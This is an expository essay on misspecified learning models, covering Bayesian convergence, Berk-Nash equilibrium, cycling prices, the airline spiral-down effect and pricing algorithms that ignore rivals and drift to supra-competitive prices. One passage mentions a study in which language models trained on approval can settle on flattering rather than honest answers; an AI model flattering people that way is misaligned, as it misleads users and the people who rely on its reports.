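# Misspecified models and mislearning in AI systems: how wrong assumptions about the environment shape learned behaviour

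## How a learner with a wrong model settles on a wrong belief

Any system that learns from data interprets the data through a model, which is a set of assumptions about what produces the data and which quantities matter. The model is *misspecified* if no setting of its adjustable parts reproduces the process that generates the data. For example, a shop might estimate how its sales depend on its own price but leave out the price charged by a competitor across the street. If the competitor ever changes its price, the shop's model is misspecified, however carefully the owner records the sales.

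Even with ample data, a learner with a misspecified model usually becomes certain of a false belief, because its model leaves out the truth. This is called *mislearning*. The learner then chooses the action that would be best if the belief were true. Economists began studying mislearning in the 1970s, in work on firms with mistaken theories of their surroundings. The same theory applies to software that sets prices, language models trained on people's approval, and systems that infer what people want from what they do.

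In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) attribute wrong models mainly to biases the learner does not notice, such as overconfidence, and to deliberate simplification of environments too complicated to represent in full. Software mostly gets its wrong models through simplification, because a designer has to decide which variables to include.

### The best fit among wrong candidates

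A learner's *model class* is the set of descriptions of the environment that it can consider. Each description θ assigns a probability distribution Qθ to an observation Y, whose true distribution is Q. The class is correctly specified if one of the Qθ equals Q, and misspecified otherwise. The learner's *belief* is a set of weights on the descriptions, adding up to one.

A Bayesian learner starts with some weight on every candidate description in its class. After each observation, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Weight therefore shifts toward the candidates that predicted better. A description outside the class starts with no weight, so it can never gain any.

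To say where this process ends, one needs a measure of how badly a candidate predicts. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(θ) = E[ log Q(Y) − log Qθ(Y) ],

where E averages over the observations that the true process produces. It is the amount of log-probability per observation that a forecaster gives up, on average, by using Qθ in place of Q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The *best-fitting model* is the candidate with the smallest divergence.

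This measure follows from Bayes' rule. Each observation adds one term to the logarithm of the ratio between two candidates' weights. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches the difference between the two candidates' divergences. After t observations, the ratio has therefore grown roughly like exp(t × difference), so even a small gap in fit eventually gives the better-fitting candidate far more weight than the other.

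Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the true model is not among the candidates a Bayesian learner considers, belief concentrates on the set of best-fitting candidates as data accumulate. That set may contain more than one candidate, in which case belief need not converge. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to model classes that no finite list of numbers can describe. Learners can reach the same best fit even without Bayesian updating. As Esponda and Pouzo recount, White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate that makes the data most probable, also converges to it.

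Their example is a fair coin and a learner that can consider only four values for the probability of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The divergences of these values from a fair coin are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so 0.6 fits best, and the learner quickly becomes certain of it. If the learner starts with equal weights and sees 50 heads in 100 flips, it favours 0.6 over 0.3, the next-best fit, by about 800 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1.

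A coin with a 0.6 probability of heads should give about 600 heads, and the observed 500 is more than six standard deviations short. The learner is still confident in 0.6 because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another, and the other three fit the data even worse. Its confidence therefore measures how far 0.6 is ahead of the other candidates, not whether any of them is a good fit.

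Suppose the learner considers only two candidates for the probability of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. A fair coin is equally far from both. Each tail triples the odds in favour of 0.25 and each head cuts them to a third, so the learner's belief changes only with the running difference between tails and heads. From even odds, three more tails than heads put about 96% of the weight on 0.25, and three more heads than tails put as much on 0.75. With a fair coin, the difference is a random walk without drift, so it will almost surely reach any size in either direction and return to zero again and again. Whatever belief it started with, the learner will therefore keep moving between near-certainty in 0.25 and near-certainty in 0.75, both of which are wrong.

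Many learners fit a line to their data, usually by least squares, instead of weighing a list of candidates. Least squares picks the intercept and slope that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the data points and the line. The slope estimates how much the outcome changes when the input rises by one unit. If the noise is normal with a known variance of one, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is half the squared gap between the true average outcome and the predicted one. A least-squares learner and a Bayesian learner therefore settle on the same best-fitting line.

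### When the learner's actions produce its data

A learner that sets prices influences the data it learns from, because its choice of price determines which part of the demand curve it sees, whereas its beliefs about a coin don't affect how the coin lands. When setting prices, the learner acts, the action produces data, the learner fits its model to the data, and the fitted model determines the next action.

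The best fit now depends on the learner's behaviour. Let K(θ, x) be the divergence of candidate θ when the learner takes action x, and let σ(x) be the share of the time it takes x. The best-fitting candidates minimise the sum of σ(x)K(θ, x) over all actions. A candidate can therefore be among them even if it is badly wrong about an action the learner rarely takes.

Esponda and Pouzo analyse the case of an overconfident worker, illustrated here with simple numbers. The worker's output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise. Her true ability is 1, but she is certain that it is 2 and never revises this belief. The true return is 1, but she doesn't know this and has to learn it. She wants to maximise her average output minus e²/2, where e is her effort, so her best effort equals her estimate of the return. Suppose that she keeps to each level of effort long enough to learn its average output,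 then re-estimates the return from that average.

She begins with the correct estimate of the return, 1, and so chooses the right effort, 1. Her output averages (1 + 1) × 1 = 2, but she expected 3. She cannot attribute the shortfall to her ability, so she lowers her estimate of the return to 2/3. She then reduces her effort to 2/3, which now looks best to her. Her output averages 1.667, and her new estimate is 1.667/2.667 = 0.625. The next estimate is 0.619, and the sequence settles at about 0.618. At that effort she expects an average output of (2 + 0.618) × 0.618 = 1.618 and gets (1 + 0.618) × 1 = 1.618, so she has no reason to change her estimate again.

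She started with the right answer, and each sensible correction took her further from it. The example is a simple case of a 2018 model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, who showed that learning can be self-defeating in this way.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The worker's resting point is an instance of a general concept, which Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced for one learner or for several that affect one another. For a single learner, a pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ over the model class such that

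1. every action x with σ(x) > 0 maximises the learner's expected payoff under μ, and
2. every candidate θ with μ(θ) > 0 minimises the sum of σ(x)K(θ, x) over all actions.

In equilibrium, the learner does what is best given its belief, and its belief is the best fit to the data its behaviour produces. With several players, each has its own model class and belief, and both conditions must hold for every player at once, given what the others do. Esponda and Pouzo proved that every finite game of the kind they study has at least one such equilibrium, though in some games the players have to mix between actions.

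Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, has the same first condition but a stricter second one, which requires each player to be right about the consequences of every available action, including those it never takes.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the feedback from a player's own behaviour must agree with the player's belief, but the belief may be wrong about anything that this behaviour never reveals. For example, a commuter who thinks the bridge is always jammed, and so always takes the tunnel, can be wrong about the bridge for decades even if their beliefs about the tunnel are accurate. Battigalli (1987) and Fudenberg and Levine (1993) introduced the concept independently, according to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026).

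A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the learner's model class contains the true model and the data fit only one account of what every action would bring. If the class contains the true model but the data don't settle what some untried action would bring, the equilibrium is self-confirming. If the class doesn't contain the true model, the equilibrium need not be either kind, and the learner can be wrong even about things it regularly observes.

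The overconfident worker, like the commuter, correctly predicts what she actually sees, but trying something else would not teach her the truth. The commuter would learn it from one trip a week over the bridge. If the worker alternates between an effort of 0 and an effort of 2, her output will average 1 and 3 respectively. Given her fixed idea of her ability, the return that best fits both figures is 0.7. She now predicts 1.4 and 2.8, which are both wrong, and she still underrates the return.

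### When behaviour settles and when it cycles

If a learner's actions converge, they converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But a learner may never reach a given equilibrium, even from a belief close to it. Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter gives a test, due to Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, for a learner with finitely many actions and outcomes. If an action is strictly the best choice under every belief that best fits the data it produces, a learner that starts near those beliefs will very probably settle on it. Otherwise, there is no such assurance. Several equilibria can pass the test at once, and which one the learner reaches then depends on early luck. In the language-model case of *Epistemic Traps* (2026), the approval rates for honest and for flattering answers determine whether there is one equilibrium, two, or an endless switching between them.

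The classic example of switching comes from Nyarko (1991), *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo use, a monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so its average revenue is 68 or 20 and the low price is better. The monopolist models demand as a straight line plus noise, which is accurate enough, but it considers only lines with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope (the drop in units sold when the price rises by 1) between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true points has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, both outside those ranges.

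Suppose the monopolist charges 2 for a long time and sees sales of 34. The only line in its class that fits has intercept 40 and slope 3. This line predicts sales of 10 at the high price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises its price. Now suppose it charges 10 for a long time and sees sales of 2. The lines that fit this have slopes between 3.1 and 3.5, and they predict a revenue of between 53.6 and 60 at the low price, compared with the 20 it is earning. So it cuts its price again, and the cycle repeats.

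The only Berk-Nash equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges the high price in one period out of 36. The best-fitting line then has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 10/3, and it predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price, which leaves the monopolist indifferent. The monopolist switches between the two prices rather than randomising, and the long-run share of high-price periods converges to 1/36. If the share drops below that, the fitted line predicts more revenue at the high price, and if it rises above, the line predicts more at the low one. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) developed the method behind this result in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* to describe learners whose actions never settle.

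The monopolist's average revenue over the cycle is (35 × 68 + 20)/36, which is also 66.7, so its forecast of average revenue is exactly right. But it expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, when the true averages are 34 and 2. Anyone who checked only the overall average would miss these errors. Nyarko showed that with a correctly specified model, the price converges to the best one.

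Misspecified learners do not always cycle. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved convergence for a family of misspecified learners who choose from a continuum of actions and whose beliefs can be summarised by a single number. Nyarko's monopolist, by contrast, has only two prices to choose from, and can change price only by jumping from one to the other.

A small flaw in the model can still lead to a large error in the belief. Esponda and Pouzo give an example from work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii. A person tries to learn from her successes and failures whether her talent is low or high. Her chance of success is effort × talent, plus a base rate. Suppose low talent is 0.2, high talent is 0.4, and hers is low. The base rate is 0.30, but she thinks it is 0.29. She also puts in less effort as she becomes surer of the answer, since there is less left to find out. At an effort of 0.04, she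 succeeds 30.8% of the time. Low talent predicts 29.8% and high talent predicts 30.6%, so high talent fits better. Whenever she comes close to believing the truth, her effort falls and her results start to favour high talent. When she is nearly certain that her talent is high, her effort is also low, so her results keep supporting that belief. This happens however slightly she underestimates the base rate, because her effort eventually falls low enough for the mistake to outweigh the difference that talent makes.

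### Other reasons for stable, wrong behaviour

A learner can settle into bad behaviour without having a wrong model, and the remedy depends on the cause.

A learner can have an accurate model but the wrong objective. Suppose a video site's owner wants satisfied viewers, but its software maximises minutes watched. The software may forecast minutes watched perfectly. The theory of misspecified learning excludes this problem. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021), for instance, assumes that the agent knows its own payoff function and is unsure only about how its actions change the state of the world. A better model helps such an agent, but it would only make the video site's software more effective at the wrong task.

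Too little exploration is hard to tell apart from a wrong model, because both produce confident false beliefs about how the world responds. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a learner whose model class contains the truth. The outcome is a straight line in the learner's action plus noise, and the learner has to estimate the intercept and the slope. It can learn the slope only if its actions vary. Each new action adds information about the slope roughly in proportion to its squared distance from the average of past actions, so a learner that repeats its average action learns nothing about the slope. If the learner's actions depend smoothly on its beliefs, a small change in belief leads to a small change in action, which yields even less information. The information adds up to too little for the learner to reach the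 truth. Kaji and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this happens with probability one for almost every true line. Their natural cases include automated systems, among them AI agents in charge of a recurring decision, that maximise each period's payoff and place no value on learning.

The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), gives an example. Suppose that an advertiser who spends effort x on a campaign gets sales of 10 + 10x on average, and that the effort costs x²/2. The best choice is x = 10. An advertiser who believes that average sales are 34 + 6x will choose x = 6, expect average sales of 70, and get 70. A whole curve of false beliefs fit the data they lead to in this way.

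The advertiser could correct its belief by experimenting. If it alternated between 4 and 8, it would expect sales of 58 and 82 but see averages of 50 and 90, and it would learn the right line from the data. Experimenting does not help Nyarko's monopolist, which charges both of its prices forever and never finds the true line, because that line is not among those it considers.

Finally, a belief that was true when the learner formed it may now be false because the environment has changed. The theory above assumes a fixed true process, which is a problem when the environment includes other learners. Esponda and Pouzo point out that players who track how often the others have taken each action are treating the others' play as stationary. That assumption is generally false while everybody is still adjusting, but it becomes accurate if play settles down. This error can therefore fade with time,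 whereas an error caused by a missing variable may persist.

### A market with two sellers

Pricing is where a missing variable is easiest to study, because a seller's rivals are an obvious thing to leave out. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, take up sellers who do exactly that. The simplest market for the purpose has two sellers with similar products and no costs. Seller 1 charges p1, seller 2 charges p2, and seller 1 sells

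q1 = a − b p1 + c p2.

Seller 2's demand is the same with the two prices swapped. Here b measures how many sales a seller loses when it raises its own price, and c measures how many it gains when its rival does the same. Both are positive, and b is larger than c.

Seller 1 earns p1(a − b p1 + c p2). For a given p2 this is highest at p1 = (a + c p2)/(2b), so seller 1's best price rises with its rival's. If both sellers are choosing their best price against the other, the two prices are equal, and solving p = (a + c p)/(2b) gives

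Nash price = a/(2b − c).

This is the competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price while the other keeps to its price.

If a single owner ran both shops and charged p in each, the combined profit would be 2p(a − (b − c)p). That is highest at

joint-monopoly price = a/(2(b − c)),

which is above the Nash price, because the owner takes into account that a higher price in one shop sends customers to the other. Any price above the Nash price is *supra-competitive*, whether the sellers agreed on it or arrived at it by accident.

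With a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, each seller earns about 0.44 at the Nash price of 2/3 and about 0.50 at the joint-monopoly price of 1. But the higher price is not stable between sellers who understand their market, because a seller whose rival charges 1 does best to charge 0.75, which earns it about 0.56. The rival's best reply to 0.75 is about 0.69, and further best replies bring both prices down to 2/3.

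All this assumes that the sellers know the demand equation. An *oblivious* seller fits a line that relates q1 to p1 alone. Leaving out p2 does no harm if the rival never changes its price, because the term c p2 is then a constant and becomes part of the intercept. With the rival's price fixed at 2/3, for example, the true relation is q1 = 4/3 − p1, which least squares can recover, and the seller's best price is 2/3, the Nash price. But if the two prices move together, the fitted slope mixes the effect of the seller's own price with the effect of its rival's, an error called omitted-variable bias.

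## An airline that ignores how its customers choose, and a wrong model that does no harm

A seller without rivals can also leave out something that matters, as when an airline that sells the same seats at two fares ignores how its customers choose between them. According to *An Airline Seat Management Model for a Single Leg Route* (Wollmer, 1992), holidaymakers often book early at the low fare and business travellers late at the high one, and many airlines enforce this pattern by requiring low-fare passengers to book in advance. If the airline sold a cheap ticket to everyone who asked, the plane could be full before the business travellers tried to book, so it holds some seats back for them. The number it holds back is the *protection level*.

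### Littlewood's rule

A well-known way to choose the protection level is a rule that Littlewood published in 1972. When a customer asks for a cheap ticket, the airline can take the low fare f2 now, or it can keep the seat and hope to sell it later at the high fare f1. Suppose it is already holding back ℓ seats. One more seat will sell at the high fare only if high-fare demand D turns out to be greater than ℓ, so keeping that seat is worth f1 × P(D > ℓ) on average. The airline should go on holding back seats until this value falls to f2, which gives

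P(D ≤ ℓ) = 1 − f2/f1.

With fares of 400 and 100, the right-hand side is 0.75. The airline holds back enough seats to meet high-fare demand on three flights out of four, and it stops selling cheap tickets once only that many seats are left.

The airline forecasts D from past high-fare sales. The rule is optimal if all the low-fare customers book first and each customer wants only one of the two fares. But some customers are flexible. They buy the low fare while it is on sale and would pay the high one if they had to. Cao, Kleywegt and Wang note in *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model* that airline booking data often show a large share of customers choosing the cheapest fare available. With such customers, high-fare demand depends on when the low fare closes, which depends on the protection level, so the airline cannot forecast that demand as a fixed quantity.

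### The spiral-down effect

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies an airline that applies Littlewood's rule to flight after flight and ignores how high-fare sales depend on the availability of cheap seats. When cheap seats are available, flexible customers buy them. The airline then records fewer high-fare sales, lowers its forecast and reserves fewer seats for high-fare customers on the next flight. That leaves more cheap seats for flexible customers, and high-fare sales fall again.

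Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, gives an example with 60 seats, fares of 400 and 100, and 50 customers per flight, all of them flexible. The airline first reserves all 60 seats for the high fare, which is the best it can do, and everyone pays 400. Because it sold 50 high-fare seats, it reserves only 50 on the second flight. The other 10 seats go at the low fare to customers who would have paid 400, and the airline makes only 40 high-fare sales.

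The airline's forecast is its record of past flights, and the rule sets the protection level at the 75th percentile of that record. The level therefore stays at 50 until three-quarters of the recorded flights have 40 high-fare sales, which happens after the fourth flight. On the fifth, the airline holds back 40 seats and sells 30 tickets at the high fare.

| Flights | Seats held back | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue per flight |
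|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

From the second flight on, each step lasts four times as long as the one before, because the airline needs more low figures each time to outweigh the old ones. By flight 257 every customer pays 100, and the airline has lost three-quarters of its revenue. It then forecasts no high-fare demand and sees none, so it has reached a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which its belief fits the data perfectly.

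Occasional experiments would not help this airline. If it held back all 60 seats on one flight in ten, it would record 50 high-fare sales on those flights and none on the others. Its model has no link between high-fare sales and the number of seats held back, so the airline would attribute the difference to chance. The 75th percentile of high-fare sales in its new record would still be zero.

Cooper and colleagues proved several results about when the spiral occurs, which Eijken restates. Suppose all customers are flexible, the same number come for every flight, and the airline records even those it turns away. If there are fewer customers than seats, the protection level never rises, and it reaches zero after a finite number of flights. If there are exactly as many customers as seats, it stays where it started. If there are more customers than seats, it rises until every seat sells at the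 high fare, so the wrong model leads to the right decision. For example, with 70 customers for 60 seats, an airline that holds back no seats sells 60 cheap tickets and turns away 10 people. It counts them as high-fare demand and holds back 10 seats on the next flight, then 20 on the one after.

The ratio of the two fares can also decide whether the protection level rises or falls. Suppose the high-fare demand the airline records equals, on average, the number of seats it held back. If the airline forecasts with a normal distribution of known variance, its protection level changes by an average of β/k after the k-th flight. When the low fare is more than half the high one, β is negative. The changes shrink with each flight, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the airline ends up holding back no seats. When the low fare is less than half the high one, β is positive and the level rises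 without limit. With an exponential distribution, the level falls to zero if the low fare is more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the high one.

Updating the wrong model can be worse than leaving it alone. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in a conference paper with the same title as the 2006 article, simulated a plane with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. The airline expects 75 low-fare customers followed by 75 high-fare ones. In fact, on average, 50 low-fare customers come first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who want only the high fare. The best protection level is 95, but under the airline's model it would be 70. If the airline kept to 70, it would earn about 91 per flight, roughly 6% less than the best possible. When it instead started at 100 and adjusted the level after each flight based on its high-fare sales, the level fell in all ten simulated runs to its worst possible value,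 where revenue is about a quarter below the best.

Eijken tested an extension of Littlewood's rule that allows for flexible customers. In simulations, it weakened the spiral but did not stop it.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

A false model can also lead a seller to the best decision. In *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, Besbes and Zeevi (2012) consider a single seller who fits a straight line, α − βp, to a demand curve, where p is the price. In each stage, the seller charges its current price for a number of periods, then a slightly different price for the same number of periods. It fits the line to the sales from that stage alone. Its current price for the next stage is α/(2β), which would maximise revenue if the line were correct. The gap between the two test prices shrinks from stage to stage, and the stages get longer so that the seller can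 still measure the difference in sales.

Suppose that average demand at price p is e^(−p/2), one of the curves in their simulations. Revenue is then highest at a price of 2. If there is no random noise, a seller that starts at 4.5 and tests a second price very close to it learns the height and slope of the curve at 4.5. If demand followed the straight line with that height and slope, the best price would be 3.25. Repeating the process from 3.25 gives 2.625 and then about 2.31, with each step halving the distance to the true best price of 2.

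At a price of 2, the fitted line is 0.736 − 0.184p. Elsewhere this line is badly wrong. At a price of 4, for example, it predicts no sales, while the true average is 0.135. But the effect of a small price change on revenue depends only on how much the seller is selling and how fast sales fall as the price rises, and the line has both of these right at 2. If λ(p) is true demand and λ′(p) its slope, the seller stops changing its price only when

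λ(p) + pλ′(p) = 0.

The true revenue, pλ(p), also peaks under this condition, so the seller can settle only at the best price, whatever the shape of the curve.

To prove that the seller does get there, Besbes and Zeevi assume that the demand curve stays the same over time, that sales fall whenever the price rises, and that revenue has a single peak within the range of allowed prices. Very large random swings in sales must be rare. The curve must also not bend too sharply, which means that at every allowed price

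λ(p)|λ″(p)| / (2λ′(p)²) < 1,

where λ″ measures the bend. Close to the best price, the left-hand side is the factor by which the remaining distance shrinks at each stage. It is zero for a straight line and one half for the exponential curve above. Finally, the gap δ between the test prices must shrink to zero, but slowly enough for the seller to tell the slope from the noise. If the seller charges each price for n periods, δ√n / log n has to grow without limit.

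With suitable stage lengths, the seller loses at most a constant times (log T)²√T in revenue over T periods, compared with charging the best price throughout, so the average loss per period goes to zero as T grows. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi had shown that even a seller who correctly assumes that demand is a straight line cannot guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √T. Assuming the wrong shape of curve therefore increases the growth rate of the loss by at most a factor of (log T)².

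The seller has to learn from prices near the one it will charge. If it always tested prices of 1 and 5 on the exponential curve, its line would put the best price at about 2.81, however much data it collected. Old data can have a similar effect. Besbes and Zeevi simulated a seller that started at a price of 4.5 on this curve and fitted its line to all its past sales. After 10,000 periods, its price was most often around 2.75, where revenue is about 5.5% below the maximum. The curve is flatter at high prices, so the early data made customers look less sensitive to price than they are near 2.

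The model must also be able to match both the height and the slope of the demand curve. Suppose the seller fixes the intercept of its line at 1, which is the true demand at a price of zero, and estimates only the slope. It settles at a price of about 1.39, where it expects sales of 0.5 and gets 0.5. But its line is steeper than the curve at that point, so it overestimates the sales it would lose by charging more and earns about 6% less than the maximum revenue. With some other demand curves, a seller that fixes the intercept keeps changing its price forever. It may then conclude that the market keeps changing, although demand is stable and its own model causes the swings.

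### When prices move with the model's error

Besbes and Zeevi's seller can compare two prices on the same demand curve, but many sellers cannot, because demand shifts with the season or differs between products. *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2019) studies a seller that observes such features, x, and faces an average demand of bp + f(x) at price p, where b is negative. The seller correctly assumes that demand is linear in price but wrongly assumes that f is linear too.

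The seller's price and the error in its model both depend on the features, so the two can be correlated. If a clothes shop charges more in December, and its sales that month jump by more than its model allows for, high prices coincide with unexpectedly high sales. The shop then concludes that customers hardly mind paying more. A rival's price can cause the same omitted-variable bias, but here the missing variable is part of the season's effect.

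Nambiar and colleagues remove the bias by randomising. In period t the seller works out the price that looks best, then flips a coin to decide whether to add or subtract a small amount, which shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4). It estimates b from these random changes alone. If Δp is the random change in a period and d is the sales in that period, the estimate is

b̂ = Σ(Δp × d) / Σ(Δp)².

The coin flips are independent of the season, so the model's error averages out of the estimate. Economists call the random change an instrumental variable. The seller then holds b̂ fixed and fits the rest of its model by least squares.

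In one simulation, the true value of b was −0.90. After 5,000 periods, the randomising seller's estimates averaged −0.91 over 200 runs. A seller that always charged the price that looked best ended up with an estimate of −0.50, the weakest price effect the simulation allowed. So did a seller that made random price changes but ran an ordinary regression on its full prices, which were still correlated with the model's error. Random changes helped only if the seller used them separately to estimate b. When f was close to linear, however, the seller using ordinary regression earned more, because its estimate had little bias and drew on all the variation in price.

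The method's loss relative to the best pricing rule that a linear model allows grows only like √T, which is the best possible rate. Its loss relative to the prices of a seller that knows f grows in proportion to T, because prices based on a linear model cannot follow a non-linear f. The seller learns the true effect of price but continues to misjudge how demand depends on the features.

Nambiar and colleagues also tested the method on three years of sales data from a chain of department stores. Ordinary regression on the chain's past prices suggested that price had almost no effect on demand, and that in one product category higher prices increased it. The researchers corrected these estimates and built a simulated market from the data. Over 35 simulated weeks, the randomising seller earned 7% to 21% more, depending on the category, than one that always charged the price that looked best,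 and came within 4% of the revenue possible with full knowledge of demand. These gains are simulated, and the demand model behind them had a median error of 32% to 42% when predicting actual sales.

### Which errors matter

The airline and the seller that fits a line both use false models, and both keep updating them with new data. They differ in whether the model includes the response that the decision depends on. The seller's best price depends on how sales change with price, which the line's slope represents. The airline's best protection level depends on how high-fare sales change with the number of seats held back, but its forecast leaves out this relationship. Even a seller whose model has the right coefficient can still go wrong, like the clothes shop, if its data mix the effect of price with something else.

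The airline could avoid the spiral without an accurate model of its customers. In Eijken's example, holding back 60, 50 and 40 seats led to 50, 40 and 30 high-fare sales. If the airline fitted a line to these three points, it would see that each extra seat held back turns a 100 ticket into a 400 one, and it would return to holding back all 60. The line is wrong below 10 seats, where it predicts negative sales, but this does not affect the decision.

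The airline would have to do this before the spiral ended, or else test large changes. Suppose it has stopped holding back seats and then tries holding back five. The remaining 55 cheap seats are enough for all 50 customers, so high-fare sales stay at zero. It will see a difference only if it holds back more than 10 seats. Small tests are enough for Besbes and Zeevi's seller because, in the markets they consider, every change in price changes average sales.

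## Two sellers that each price as if they were alone

A seller can test two prices, measure the change in its sales, and still misjudge its customers if a rival changed its own price at the same time. The economist Alan Kirman began studying this problem in 1975, with two sellers that each overlook the other. Kirman (2010), in *Learning in agent based models*, returns to the case. Each seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales,

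q = α + βp,

where β is the slope and should be negative. It then charges the best price on that line, −α/(2β), adds the new sales figure to its records, and fits the line again. This routine goes by the name *estimate-then-optimise*.

Kirman concedes that a seller with a single rival would hardly overlook it. The mistake is easier to make in a larger market, where a supermarket, for example, has to decide how far away another shop must be before it stops counting as a competitor. Cooper and colleagues studied the same problem in revenue management, where sellers often use demand models that leave out competitors' prices. They found that two such sellers can end up at the Nash price, at the joint-monopoly price, or at one of many other prices that depend on how they started. The outcome varies with what the sellers know about demand beforehand and how they estimate the rest.

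A little algebra shows how each outcome can arise. True demand for seller 1 is again q1 = a − b p1 + c p2. The examples use a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, so the Nash price is 2/3 and the joint-monopoly price is 1. There is no random noise.

### Sellers that already know part of the demand curve

Suppose each seller knows that raising its price by one unit costs it b sales, and has to learn only the intercept of its line. After each period it adds b p1 to its sales, which gives a + c p2, and it averages these figures over time. Its estimate of the intercept is therefore a plus c times the rival's average past price, and its next price is

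(a + c × rival's average past price)/(2b).

This is the best reply to the rival's average past price, although the seller has never looked at the rival's prices. If both sellers start at 1, they charge 0.75 in the second period and about 0.72 in the third. Kirman shows that prices in this case converge to the Nash price, which is 2/3 here. Game theorists already called this process fictitious play, in which each player replies to the average of its opponent's past actions.

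Now suppose each seller knows a, the sales it would make if both prices were zero, and has to learn only the slope. If both sellers charge p, each sells a − (b − c)p. Each assumes it would sell a at a price of zero, so it concludes that it loses b − c sales for each unit it adds to its price. The best price on that line is a/(2(b − c)), the joint-monopoly price. In the example, two sellers that both charge 0.8 sell 0.6 each. Each estimates a slope of −(1 − 0.6)/0.8 = −0.5 and charges 1 from then on.

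Sellers that start at different prices do not reach a/(2(b − c)) immediately, but it is the only price at which they can both settle. If the prices stay at p1 and p2, seller 1 estimates a slope of −(b − c p2/p1) and keeps p1 only if 2b p1 − 2c p2 = a. Seller 2 keeps p2 only if the same equation holds with the prices swapped. The only solution to the two equations is p1 = p2 = a/(2(b − c)).

Seller 1 knows the true value of a but uses it as the intercept of the wrong demand curve. When the rival charges p2, the curve that seller 1 faces has intercept a + c p2. Its sales include customers whom the rival's price has driven away, and because it fixes the intercept at a, it can account for them only by making the line flatter. A seller that knows the true value of a therefore ends up further from the Nash price than one that knows the true slope.

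### Sellers that learn both

A seller that knows neither number has to estimate the slope from how its sales change when its own price changes. Suppose both sellers raise their prices from 0.8 to 1. Seller 1's sales fall from 0.6 to 0.5, but they would have fallen to 0.4 if the rival had stayed at 0.8. Some customers who would have left for the rival stay because its price rose too, so seller 1 sees only half the effect of its own price.

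In general, least squares gives seller 1 a slope of

β = −b + c r,

where r is the coefficient from regressing the rival's price on seller 1's own price. It measures how much the rival's price has risen, on average, when seller 1's price rose by one unit. The term c r is the omitted-variable bias. It is positive when the two prices have tended to rise and fall together, and it makes demand look less sensitive to price than it is. When they have tended to move in opposite directions, demand looks more sensitive than it is.

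The bias determines where prices can come to rest. Suppose both sellers have settled at the same price p, have the same r, and sell q each. Each seller's line passes through this point. The price is the best one on a line of slope −(b − c r) only if a small change in price leaves revenue unchanged, which requires q = (b − c r)p. True sales are q = a − (b − c)p. Setting the two equal gives

p = a/(2b − c(1 + r)).

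When r is the same for both sellers, it equals the correlation between their prices, so it lies between −1 and 1. The resting price can therefore be anything from a/(2b) to the joint-monopoly price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) derives the same range. Here are four cases from the example market.

| r | Fitted line | Resting price | Revenue per seller | Revenue from the best reply to the rival |
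|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 − 1.5p | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.391 |
| 0 | 1.333 − p | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.75p | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 − 0.5p | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |

Only with r = 0 does each seller's price turn out to be its best reply to the other.

Leaving the rival's price out of the model does little harm when that price barely affects a seller's sales, but the possible harm grows as the products become closer substitutes. The joint-monopoly price is about 6% above the Nash price when c = 0.1, 50% above it when c = 0.5, and three times as high when c = 0.8.

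### How a few early prices can decide the outcome

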